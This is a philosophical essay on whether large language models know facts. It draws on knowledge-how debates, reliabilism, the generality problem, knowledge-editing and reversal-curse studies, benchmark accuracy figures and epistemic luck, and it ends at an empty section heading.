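The inference from answering to knowing looks weak on its own. A quiz contestant can answer a question by guessing, and a cash register in a sense answers the question of what a customer owes. Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that they rely on the whole range of things ChatGPT does, which is far wider than any cash register's. But then much of their argument depends on that range, and no single correct answer shows that the model knows anything.

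The entailment thesis is the claim that knowing something entails believing it. If the experiments are a good guide, the thesis is plausible only for thin belief, which is representing something as true in some undemanding way. So even if ChatGPT knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it follows only that ChatGPT believes this in the thin sense. The stronger claim that ChatGPT is on a par with humans needs separate support.

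*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the more modest position that people's habit of describing models in mental terms gives some reason to credit them with knowledge, belief and other states that can be understood in undemanding terms. Other evidence could outweigh this reason, and attributing consciousness requires more caution. This position fits the survey evidence better than the whole-hog view does, but it relies on an undemanding notion of belief that nobody has spelled out precisely.

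Those who deny that models have beliefs can use the entailment thesis to argue that models have no knowledge either. On this view, a model only holds information, much as an encyclopedia does, though a reader could still come to know things from the model. This argument depends on the premise that models lack beliefs. The entailment thesis rules out knowledge without belief, but it doesn't establish whether a model has either, so each side needs independent evidence about models' beliefs or their knowledge.

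The remaining option is to reject the thesis that knowledge requires belief and treat knowledge as a capacity. The philosopher Joseph Margolis, whom Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel cite, described knowledge as involving a "capacity to provide the right information in the right way". A model that dependably answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital seems to have such a capacity, whether or not it believes anything. But Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that nothing can have the capacity that knowledge requires without at least a little of the tendency that makes up belief. Their comparison with juggling also creates a problem for anyone who says that models know facts, because being able to juggle is knowing how to do something rather than knowing a fact.

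## Does a language model know facts, or only how to answer questions?

A language model that reliably answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital might be skilled at answering questions without knowing any facts about Australia, just as a juggler may keep the balls in the air without being able to state any truths about how she does it. Whether that is possible depends on how knowledge-how relates to knowledge-that, which philosophers have debated since Gilbert Ryle distinguished them in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

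### Ryle's regress

Ryle's target was what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts. He observed that no set of truths would turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one, and that people learn skills gradually but can take in a fact all at once. His best-known argument is that the legend leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives several versions. In the simplest, knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition, and people must contemplate a proposition before they can act on it. Then:

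1. To make a good chess move, a player uses her knowledge of how to play.
2. This is knowledge of some proposition, so she must contemplate it first.
3. Contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do it.
4. This too consists in knowing a proposition, which she must contemplate first, and so on without end.

Nobody could ever make a move, so Ryle concluded that knowing how is not a matter of knowing truths.

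The argument's weak point is its assumption about contemplation. Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that someone who turns a knob and pushes a door to leave a room shows that she knows this will open it, even if she doesn't think about that fact. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson add that only intentional actions use knowledge-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If someone can contemplate a proposition unintentionally, doing so requires no knowledge-how, and the regress stops.

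Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, went further and argued that knowledge-how is a species of knowledge-that. Part of their case is linguistic. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where her piano is", and to know where the piano is, Mary must know a proposition that answers the question "Where is it?". By the same reasoning,

*s* knows how to do *A* if and only if, for some way *w* of doing *A*, *s* knows that *w* is a way *s* could do *A*.

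This condition seems too easy to satisfy. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her and now knows a true proposition of the right form, but would still sink. Intellectualists often answer that the beginner must grasp the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, a form that can guide swimming. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and other critics suspect it brings in knowledge-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already perform.

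Pretraining adjusts a network's weights little by little, which looks more like the gradual learning of a skill that Ryle described than like being told a fact. On Ryle's view, a model could learn how to answer questions without knowing the answers as facts. On Stanley and Williamson's view, a model that knew how to answer questions would have to know at least one proposition, but that proposition would be about a way of answering and might have nothing to do with the subject of the question. For example, an actor who speaks no Hungarian could learn to reply "Canberra" whenever a colleague says a certain Hungarian sentence. He would know that this is a correct way to answer, but he might have no idea that the question was about the capital of Australia.

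Saying that a model has only knowledge-how is also a stronger claim than it sounds. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps her cigarette packet. Susie reliably annoys Joe when she tries to, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him, because she couldn't intentionally annoy him by tapping the packet. Many philosophers hold that knowing how to do something is being able to do it intentionally. If they are right and models have no intentions, then models don't know how to answer questions either.

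### Knowledge as reliable success

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul propose that a language model could have "instrumental knowledge", which they define as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of what it can do. They suggest that a model works out from a prompt what task it faces, as when "TL;DR" signals that a summary should follow, and uses this to predict the next word. They contrast instrumental knowledge with "worldly" knowledge, which requires a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of real things and processes.

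Paul developed the account in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, in terms that resemble the traditional analysis of knowledge. The instrument is next-word generation, and an instrumental belief is a state that guides its successful use. Reliable success justifies the belief. In the Canberra case, the belief would be whatever state of the network leads it to write "Canberra" when someone asks for Australia's capital. That state is justified if it reliably leads to correct answers.

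A thermostat appears to meet the same conditions. Its instrument is the switch that turns on the boiler, and the bend in its metal strip reliably guides how it uses that switch. So the account seems to imply that the thermostat knows that the room is below 19 degrees. Yildirim and Paul could reply that instrumental knowledge requires success across a wide range of tasks, and a thermostat has only one. That excludes the thermostat, but it's not obvious why range should matter to whether something knows a particular fact, since a child who has learned only one capital city still knows that one. Alternatively, they could consistently accept that a thermostat has a little instrumental knowledge, but then saying that a model has instrumental knowledge of Canberra would not establish much.

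Goddu and colleagues argue that a language model is a tool and can no more know things than a map can know the way home. They also argue that prediction, however good, does not amount to causal understanding. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light repeat on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence. The example shows that prediction is possible without causal understanding, but it doesn't help to show that models know no facts, because the person watching the wall does seem to know that green comes after red. Similarly, someone can know that Canberra is Australia's capital without knowing how it became the capital.

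Yildirim and Paul's contrast between instrumental and worldly knowledge depends on the extent to which language models lack world models, which is disputed. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they used "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were rather than imagining the objects. But ten attempts at each wording with one model from 2023 are weak evidence, and they also report results that suggest language models do have world models.

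The best-known evidence on this question comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves from more than a million randomly generated games, without giving it a picture of the board. They could read the whole board state from the model's activations, and when they altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Yildirim and Paul caution that Othello is a tiny domain and that the training games covered it densely. For models trained on ordinary text, they cite a correlation of only about 0.2 between how similar colours are in the models' representations and how similar they look to people.

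Paul's three conditions apply whether or not a language model has a world model, since it could succeed reliably either way. The claim that its knowledge differs in kind from a person's does depend on its lacking a world model. But the difference may be smaller for knowledge of capital cities than for knowledge of how to balance boxes, since a person can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without simulating any physical process.

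### Tacit knowledge and the Eiffel Tower

Reliable answers can come from very different mechanisms, and it may matter which one a model has. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. It falls between having a rule written down, as in a database, and merely behaving as the rule predicts. An image classifier that correctly sorts cats from dogs may be using their ears or their pupils, and its record on ordinary pictures fits both rules. Davies wanted to identify the rule that actually guides the system. He set three conditions:

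- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism produces all of them.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs with similar meanings share some physical property that sends them to that mechanism.

The causal condition is the most important one for distinguishing knowledge of a fact from memorised answers. Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" with "Paris". Changing the mechanism behind one answer also changes the other if both depend on that mechanism, but not if the network has memorised the sentences separately.

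Davies thought that neural networks don't meet the condition on syntactic structure, because a word such as "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding proposes a weaker requirement. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough for related inputs to go through the same processing.

Her main evidence is a study of knowledge editing, which means changing a model's weights to replace a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues disrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to certain middle layers. The researchers then rewrote weights there to make the model place the Eiffel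 Tower in Rome, for instance. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the new answer became more probable than the original for 96% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was the more probable one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing.

Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that a single mechanism underlies each such fact. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict where an edit would work best. Editing layers where tracing had not located the fact could work just as well. Budding acknowledges that tracing may therefore fail to find the mechanism, and that a fact may be spread over several layers.

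Their finding also makes a successful edit weaker evidence of how a model stores a fact. An edit may work at many points in the network, including points where the original fact isn't stored. It may add a strong new association that overrides the old one, in which case it shows little about how the model stored the original fact. The success with reworded prompts still supports part of Budding's argument, because it shows that the network processes different wordings in similar ways.

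If editing a language model teaches it a new fact, the edit should also change its answers about what follows from that fact. Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect to travel to Italy to see it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested for such changes in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that editing methods often failed to make them consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The editing failures may come from the methods used, and they don't show that facts learned in ordinary training are equally isolated from their consequences.

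Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense. One traditional reason for doubt is that people can use a belief for many purposes, whereas tacit knowledge usually serves only one, such as forming grammatical sentences. Two groups of experiments show that a model can be limited to using what it has learned in narrow ways.

### Tom Cruise's mother

Someone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually also say who her son is. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

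That comparison is hard to interpret, since far more text on the internet starts from Tom Cruise than from his mother. So the researchers also invented people, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne, and trained GPT-3 further on sentences that always gave the name first for some people and the description first for others. After training on descriptions followed by names, GPT-3 supplied the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. After training on names followed by descriptions, it supplied the right description for 50% of names and the right name for none of the descriptions. In that second case, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

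This looks like a habit of continuing text in one direction rather than knowledge of who Uriah Hawthorne is. But the failure concerned facts GPT-3 had learned through training. Berglund and colleagues pointed out that models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 and found that they could largely fix the problem by having a model write out inferences from the training facts and adding these to the training data. Olga Golovneva and colleagues had already reduced it in 2024 by also training models on reversed text.

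In Calderon and colleagues' test on Wikipedia facts, models no longer had trouble with reversed questions when they could choose the answer from a list. At least for those facts, the models seem to have stored the connection but had trouble producing it. Similarly, a person who can translate a Finnish word into English may struggle to translate the English word back into Finnish. Few people can recite the alphabet backwards, but nobody concludes from this that they don't know it. GPT-3's failure with the invented people was more severe, because even the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed no trace of the connection.

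### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues studied a different kind of failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. The researchers named this pattern after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

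"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. They scored failures from 0, for no errors, to 1, for performance no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing them. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no recognition questions right, so 0.55 means about 27 wrong answers in 100.

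Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns, so a few well-chosen questions will expose them. If models misunderstand in other ways, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding. That is a good reason not to infer understanding from a correct definition, but the contrast with people is easy to exaggerate, since many pupils can define a metaphor and still fail to spot one. Rhyme may also be an unusually hard case for systems that process text as tokens rather than sound.

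In another test, models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether their own text was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to 0. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 also often misapplied concepts it had defined. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

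If a model can define a concept but misapplies it, one could say that it knows a fact, the definition, but lacks a skill. Ryle would probably have disagreed, because he held that knowing a rule of inference requires following it when reasoning, and that reciting it is not enough. On his view, a model that recites the ABAB rule and then breaks it has at most learned how to answer requests for definitions.

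The same doubt could apply to knowing that Canberra is Australia's capital, because that requires some grasp of what a capital is. If a model defined "capital" correctly but placed Australia's parliament in Sydney, that would give us reason to doubt it had this grasp. A model would have a better claim to know the fact if it also used it to work out where a new ambassador to Australia will probably live.

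## Is a reliable process enough for knowledge?

A model that names capital cities correctly almost every time has a good record, whatever goes on inside it. According to process reliabilism, a record like that can justify a belief. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) launched the theory. He argued that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that caused it.

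### Goldman's two rules

Goldman needed two rules, because some processes start from beliefs and others do not:

1. A *belief-independent* process takes no beliefs as inputs. If such a process is reliable, the beliefs that come directly from it are justified.
2. A *belief-dependent* process has beliefs among its inputs. If such a process is conditionally reliable, and the input beliefs are themselves justified, then the beliefs that come directly from it are justified.

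On this theory, no other beliefs are justified. A process is reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true, and conditionally reliable if enough of them are true when its inputs are true. Goldman left "enough" vague but said it need not mean all. The theory includes conditional reliability because even good reasoning often leads to a false conclusion when a premise is false.

Seeing a tree falls under the first rule, and inference and memory fall under the second. A model's direct answer could fall under either. If training gave the model a belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then answering is a kind of remembering, so the second rule applies and the training must also have been reliable. If the belief arises only when someone asks, the input is a question rather than a belief, and the first rule applies.

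A chain of thought looks like a case for the second rule, because each written step feeds into the next. Goldman noticed that his rules count the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning as justified even when small chances of error at each step make it unreliable. If a model reasons in 20 steps, each correct 95% of the time when the previous one was correct, and any error spoils the conclusion, the whole chain succeeds only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains, and that a stricter theory might exclude them.

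The theory seems to suit machines because it requires neither awareness nor reasons. Goldman wanted it to allow that animals and young children have justified beliefs, although they have no views about where their beliefs come from. He also thought that an adult who has forgotten all the evidence for a belief can still be justified in holding it. So it need not matter that a model can't say where it learned about Canberra. But the theory still requires the process to produce a belief.

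Later in the paper, Goldman added a condition about evidence that a thinker ignores. Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that those memories are mostly invented. Jones keeps believing his memories. Goldman thought these beliefs were unjustified because another reliable process was available to Jones. If he had weighed what his parents said, he would have given the beliefs up. By the same rule, a model's quick, correct answer might be unjustified if the model would have withdrawn it after reasoning for longer. That depends on whether the longer reasoning counts as "available", a term Goldman admitted was vague.

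A belief that is justified in Goldman's sense is not always knowledge. It may be false, or it may be true only by luck, as when someone who has relied on clocks for years reads the correct time from a stopped one.

### One answer, many accuracies

Suppose someone asks a model in Faroese for the capital of Palau, a small country in the Pacific, and it correctly answers "Ngerulmud". Here are some invented figures for how often the model is right:

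| What the model was doing | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | 80% |
| Answering a question about a capital | 98% |
| Answering a question about a rare fact in a minor language | 35% |
| Answering this exact question, always choosing the most probable token | 100% |

All four descriptions are true of the same event. If justification requires 90% accuracy, the answer is justified on the second and fourth descriptions but not on the first and third. We therefore can't use reliabilism to decide whether the answer is justified until we specify which description counts.

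This is the generality problem. Goldman had raised it himself, and Conee and Feldman developed it into a detailed objection to reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her process can be described as using vision, as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as looking through a solid obstruction, which happens to be glass. They argue that a solution must pick the relevant type of process by a general principle, give sensible verdicts, and remain a theory about reliability. A theory with just two types, "belief based on good evidence" and "belief based on bad evidence", would fail the third condition because it would really judge beliefs by their evidence.

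Conee and Feldman argued that everyday descriptions are too broad. A quick glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Scientific descriptions don't settle the matter either, because one event in the brain can be an electrochemical process, a visual process and an act of face recognition. They called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

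James Beebe proposed a statistical solution in 2004. His method starts with all processes that solve the same kind of problem in the same way, then divides them by every factor that affects accuracy until no such factor remains. Dutant and Olsson replied in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) that this either gives no definite result or makes reliability the same as truth. The Palau case shows how the second could happen. If the model is right in one wording and wrong in another, wording is a relevant factor. The division would continue until each class contained only right answers or only wrong ones, and every correct answer would then count as reliable.

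Some reliabilists reply that every theory of justified belief faces this problem. Juan Comesaña argues that any such theory has to say what a belief is based on, which raises the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman also came to doubt that a single correct description of the process is necessary. Someone who watches a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it. That seems right in her case, since her record is good however one describes it, but it doesn't help with Palau, where reasonable descriptions give success rates of 98% and 35%.

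### Buijsman's local range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, keeps the description of the process broad but measures its reliability over a narrower set of cases. He discusses a user who believes whatever an AI system outputs. Most such systems do badly when measured over all possible inputs. In one study, an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Buijsman thinks users can still gain justified beliefs from such systems, so justification cannot depend on reliability over all inputs.

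He proposes to count only cases that resemble the actual one in two ways:

- **Content:** the system gives a similar answer, or a similar answer would have been correct. The second part ensures that its misses count too.
- **Input:** the input differs from the actual one only by small and plausible changes.

His best example is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% accurate for the group with the lowest accuracy. A user can therefore be justified in believing its guess about a white man's face even though it is unreliable for other faces.

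Buijsman adds that the reliability must not be accidental, and that nobody may choose the range by looking for cases where the process succeeds. Otherwise, someone who multiplies numbers by adding them would count as reliable for 2 × 2.

The proposal works less well for facts than for photographs, because many different pictures contain a dog but only one country has Ngerulmud as its capital. If "similar content" means the same fact, the range includes only different ways of asking one question, and a model could score 100% because it had memorised one sentence. The range should therefore include other facts, perhaps the capitals of nearby island states, but then someone has to decide how near a state must be to count.

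Similarity between inputs is also harder to measure for text. Deleting two letters from "What is the capital of Australia?" turns "Australia" into "Austria" and changes the right answer, while "Where does the Australian parliament sit?" has the same answer as the original question but shares few words with it. It is also unclear whether a question in Faroese is close to the same question in English, and the model's successes in English raise its measured reliability on the Faroese question only if it is. Buijsman asks for ranges that are reasonably large but not too large, which doesn't settle the matter.

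So the generality problem remains, because we still have to decide where to draw the range. But Buijsman's proposal is an improvement, because a tester can fix a measure of similarity in advance and get definite results from it. The proposal also explains why a high average score is a poor reason to trust an answer to an unusual question.

### How accurate are models?

People who design factual tests have to choose a range of questions as well. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a set of 1,000 short questions that Google compiled from an earlier OpenAI test. Politics makes up 18% of the set, science and technology 16%, music 10% and history 5%. OpenAI selected questions that GPT-4 found difficult, so a model's score probably understates how often it is right about easy facts, such as the capital of France.

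Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to guess and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction. The change makes it easier to compare how much models can recall, but it makes the scores less useful to a reliabilist. Goldman listed guesswork among the processes that don't justify beliefs, and a forced guess may not express a belief.

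Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took the opposite approach and told models to answer only if they were confident. Their 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They kept only questions hard enough to require expert knowledge. The last two columns below are calculated from their published figures and leave out partly correct answers.

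| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | about 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | about 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | about 42% |

The last column is closest to what Goldman meant by reliability, because a process that produces no belief doesn't produce a false one. By that measure, Claude 4.1 Opus was more reliable than GPT-5, though it answered fewer questions correctly. None of the four models was reliable enough on these questions to justify a belief. The best model also varied by subject, with models from three companies leading in the six fields.

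*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known matters on which documented accounts differ. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one verified answer but were much less likely to give all of them. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5.48% of the time on average, and the best one with over a trillion did so 52.38% of the time. A model can therefore be very reliable at giving an answer that some source supports but unreliable at reporting all the documented accounts.

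Accuracy also depends on how common a fact is. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts but had more trouble recalling those from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training data, which the companies don't publish. Other researchers, including Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues in 2023, had traced errors on rare facts to a failure to memorise them. Whether the problem is memorisation or recall, a reliabilist would say that a model's beliefs about famous things are better justified than its beliefs about obscure ones.

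### When is the user justified?

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a theory of the user's side in 2018, at first for computer simulations. They called it computational reliabilism. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain it, a user can be justified in trusting a system's outputs if it has a history of producing correct ones, even if nobody understands its inner workings. Four kinds of safeguard support this trust:

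1. formal checks and tests of performance;
2. tests under varied conditions;
3. a history of successful and unsuccessful uses in the field;
4. the judgement of relevant experts.

The theory leaves open whether the system has beliefs or knows anything, so it suits the question of what a person can learn from the system.

The statistics behind the first safeguard are precise. Suppose a tester draws *N* questions at random from the same pool as the questions users will ask, and the developers have never used them to build the model. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then says that

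P(test score differs from true accuracy by more than *δ*) ≤ 2e^(−2*Nδ*²).

With 1,000 questions, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than five percentage points is less than 1.4%. But this guarantee covers only questions from the same pool as the benchmark, and people's questions come from elsewhere. It also fails if the test questions have leaked into the training data, which Epoch AI suspects happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

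Grote and colleagues also worry that the third and fourth safeguards depend on a field having settled standards for using such systems. Machine learning often unsettles those standards. For example, people disagree about how much judges should rely on computed risk scores. For a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, it is unclear even which experts should set the standards.

A user who tests a chatbot alone might make the mistake in Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge is therefore right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. If it is, every step seems to meet simple reliabilism's standard for knowledge, although she has never checked the tank. Someone who asks a chatbot 100 questions, believes all the answers and therefore scores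 it 100 out of 100 has done the same. One proposed remedy is to reject any investigation that could not have counted against its conclusion. To meet this requirement, the user would have to compare some of the answers with a separate source, such as an atlas.

### The clairvoyant and the human thermometer

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough for justification. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. One day a belief that the President is in New York simply comes to him, and it is true. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified.

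Keith Lehrer's 1990 example is closer to the case of a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer connected to a computer in Mr Truetemp's head, and the device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denied that he knows it. Someone who reads an ordinary thermometer can know the temperature because she has reason to trust thermometers, whereas Truetemp doesn't know that he is relying on one.

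The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies to Norman's case, which also bear on Truetemp's. Goldman suggested that people carry mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles methods on the bad list, such as extrasensory perception, so people judge Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This suggestion explains people's judgment without showing that it is correct. It may also help explain disagreements about language models, since believing a chatbot's answers is on some people's good list and other people's bad list.

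Jack Lyons replied that reliability isn't sufficient. He held that a belief not based on inference must also come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Truetemp's implant did not develop this way. A language model's ability to answer questions arguably does better on this test, because it developed through learning within limits set by the network's design. A fact that an engineer inserted by editing the weights would be more like the implant.

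Goldman also suggested that Norman has some justification but that something else cancels it. Perhaps Norman should have reflected that people generally don't have such powers. A similar thought could count against a language model, since its training text probably contains many warnings that language models make things up. But those warnings are about models in general, so they are weak evidence against an answer on a subject where the model is nearly always right.

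Both stories depend on a contrast between one belief and the person's other beliefs. Norman can usually tell whether he saw something or read it, but he can't tell where his belief about the President came from. A model may have no such contrast, since all its direct answers come from the same kind of computation. One could conclude that all of those answers are as bad as Norman's belief, or that the story tells us little about a thinker so unlike him. The choice depends on whether a belief needs reasons that the thinker can access, which internalists and externalists disagree about.

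The cases cast more doubt on the user's knowledge. Someone who believes a chatbot with no idea whether it is reliable is in much the same position as Norman, but can easily change that by finding out how accurate the chatbot is.

### Errors that no person would make

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, imagined a man called Roger who is extremely good at recognising cubes in photographs. Roger is rarely wrong, but when he is, he calls a cube something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought such a mistake would make us less confident that even Roger's correct beliefs about cubes are justified.

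*Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs 2023) applies this to machines. It defines a strange error as an output that is wildly wrong by human standards and results from a change in the input that people don't notice or consider irrelevant. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Some unaltered photographs cause similar mistakes.

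Suppose an oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI gets 990 right, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. A simple reliabilist would say the AI's answer is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that comparing the number of errors is not enough, because the kind of errors also matters.

Their example doesn't support them very well. Eligibility is a yes-or-no question, and they doubt that an answer to such a question can be wildly wrong. If the AI's ten errors are no worse than the doctor's fifty, and nothing suggests that this patient is one of the ten, it is hard to see why the AI's answer would be less justified. Their point is stronger where there are hundreds of possible diagnoses and a bizarre one could do serious harm. But the risk of harm is a reason to check an answer before acting on it, and doesn't by itself make the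 answer less likely to be true.

A reliabilist can also count many strange errors against a system's reliability, just like other errors. Inputs that look the same to a person are presumably similar, and Buijsman includes such cases in the local range he uses to judge reliability. If tiny changes often made the system fail, it would be unreliable in that range even if its average accuracy were excellent.

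Humphreys suggested amending reliabilism instead, so that a system counts as reliable only if none of its outputs is further from the truth than some fixed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no amount of testing could prove that a system meets this limit. Enforcing it might also mean replacing an accurate system with one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind.

Strange errors make it harder for users to decide which answers to check. Most people can guess where a doctor or a geography teacher is likely to make mistakes, and will look up the capital of Palau but not the capital of France. They may guess wrong with a language model, as GPT-4's trouble with "sphere" and "cube" suggests.

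## When is a correct answer only luck?

A reliable method can still produce a belief that is true by luck, as the stopped clock shows. But some kinds of luck don't prevent knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank teller who glances up just as a robber's mask slips and recognises the bank's president. She was lucky to see his face, but she knows who robbed the bank. The philosopher Mylan Engel calls this evidential luck, because she got the evidence by chance but the evidence is good. He contrasts it with veritic luck, where a belief is true by accident even given the evidence for it.

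Language models have a lot of evidential luck. Whether a model can name the capital of Palau may depend on which web pages its developers happened to collect, and that doesn't count against its knowing the answer.

Many test answers that a model learns from leaked training data can still count as knowledge. A pupil who finds a trustworthy answer sheet before a geography exam has cheated, but afterwards she does know the capital of Palau. A model that learned the fact from a leaked answer key is in a similar position. The leak mainly harms the examiner, who can no longer infer from the score how well the model will do on other questions. But if the model has learned only that the answer to question 14 is "C", it would fail if someone shuffled the options, and its success would be no evidence of a belief about Palau.

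### Sheep, barns and forged letters

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, distinguishes two ways veritic luck can arise. In one of his examples, Roddy looks into a field and mistakes a sheep-shaped object for a sheep. Roddy's eyesight is good, but his belief that there is a sheep in the field is true only because a real one happens to be hidden behind the object. Luck has intervened between his reason for the belief and the fact. Gettier's own cases, such as the man with ten coins in his pocket, work the same way.

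The other example comes from a 1976 paper by Goldman. Barney is driving through an area where most of the apparent barns are only painted fronts. By chance he looks at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. His belief comes directly from seeing a real barn, but he is lucky in his surroundings, because he would have been wrong about almost any other "barn" nearby.

Philosophers largely agree that Roddy doesn't know, but they disagree about Barney. Pritchard denies that Barney knows, although he accepts that Barney is using his ordinary ability to recognise barns. He compares Barney to a pianist who plays with her usual skill in a room surrounded by water, even though the walls could give way at any moment. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that luck in the surroundings does not undermine knowledge the way intervening luck does.

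A language model could be in Barney's position too. Suppose a model is very good at telling from style who wrote an old letter. An archivist gives it a letter by Charles Darwin, and it correctly answers "Darwin". The archivist took the letter from a box where every other letter is a forgery good enough to fool the model. The model processed the real letter as well as it would have anywhere else. If Barney knows that he is looking at a barn, the forgeries don't stop the model from knowing who wrote the letter.

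### A Gettier case for a language model

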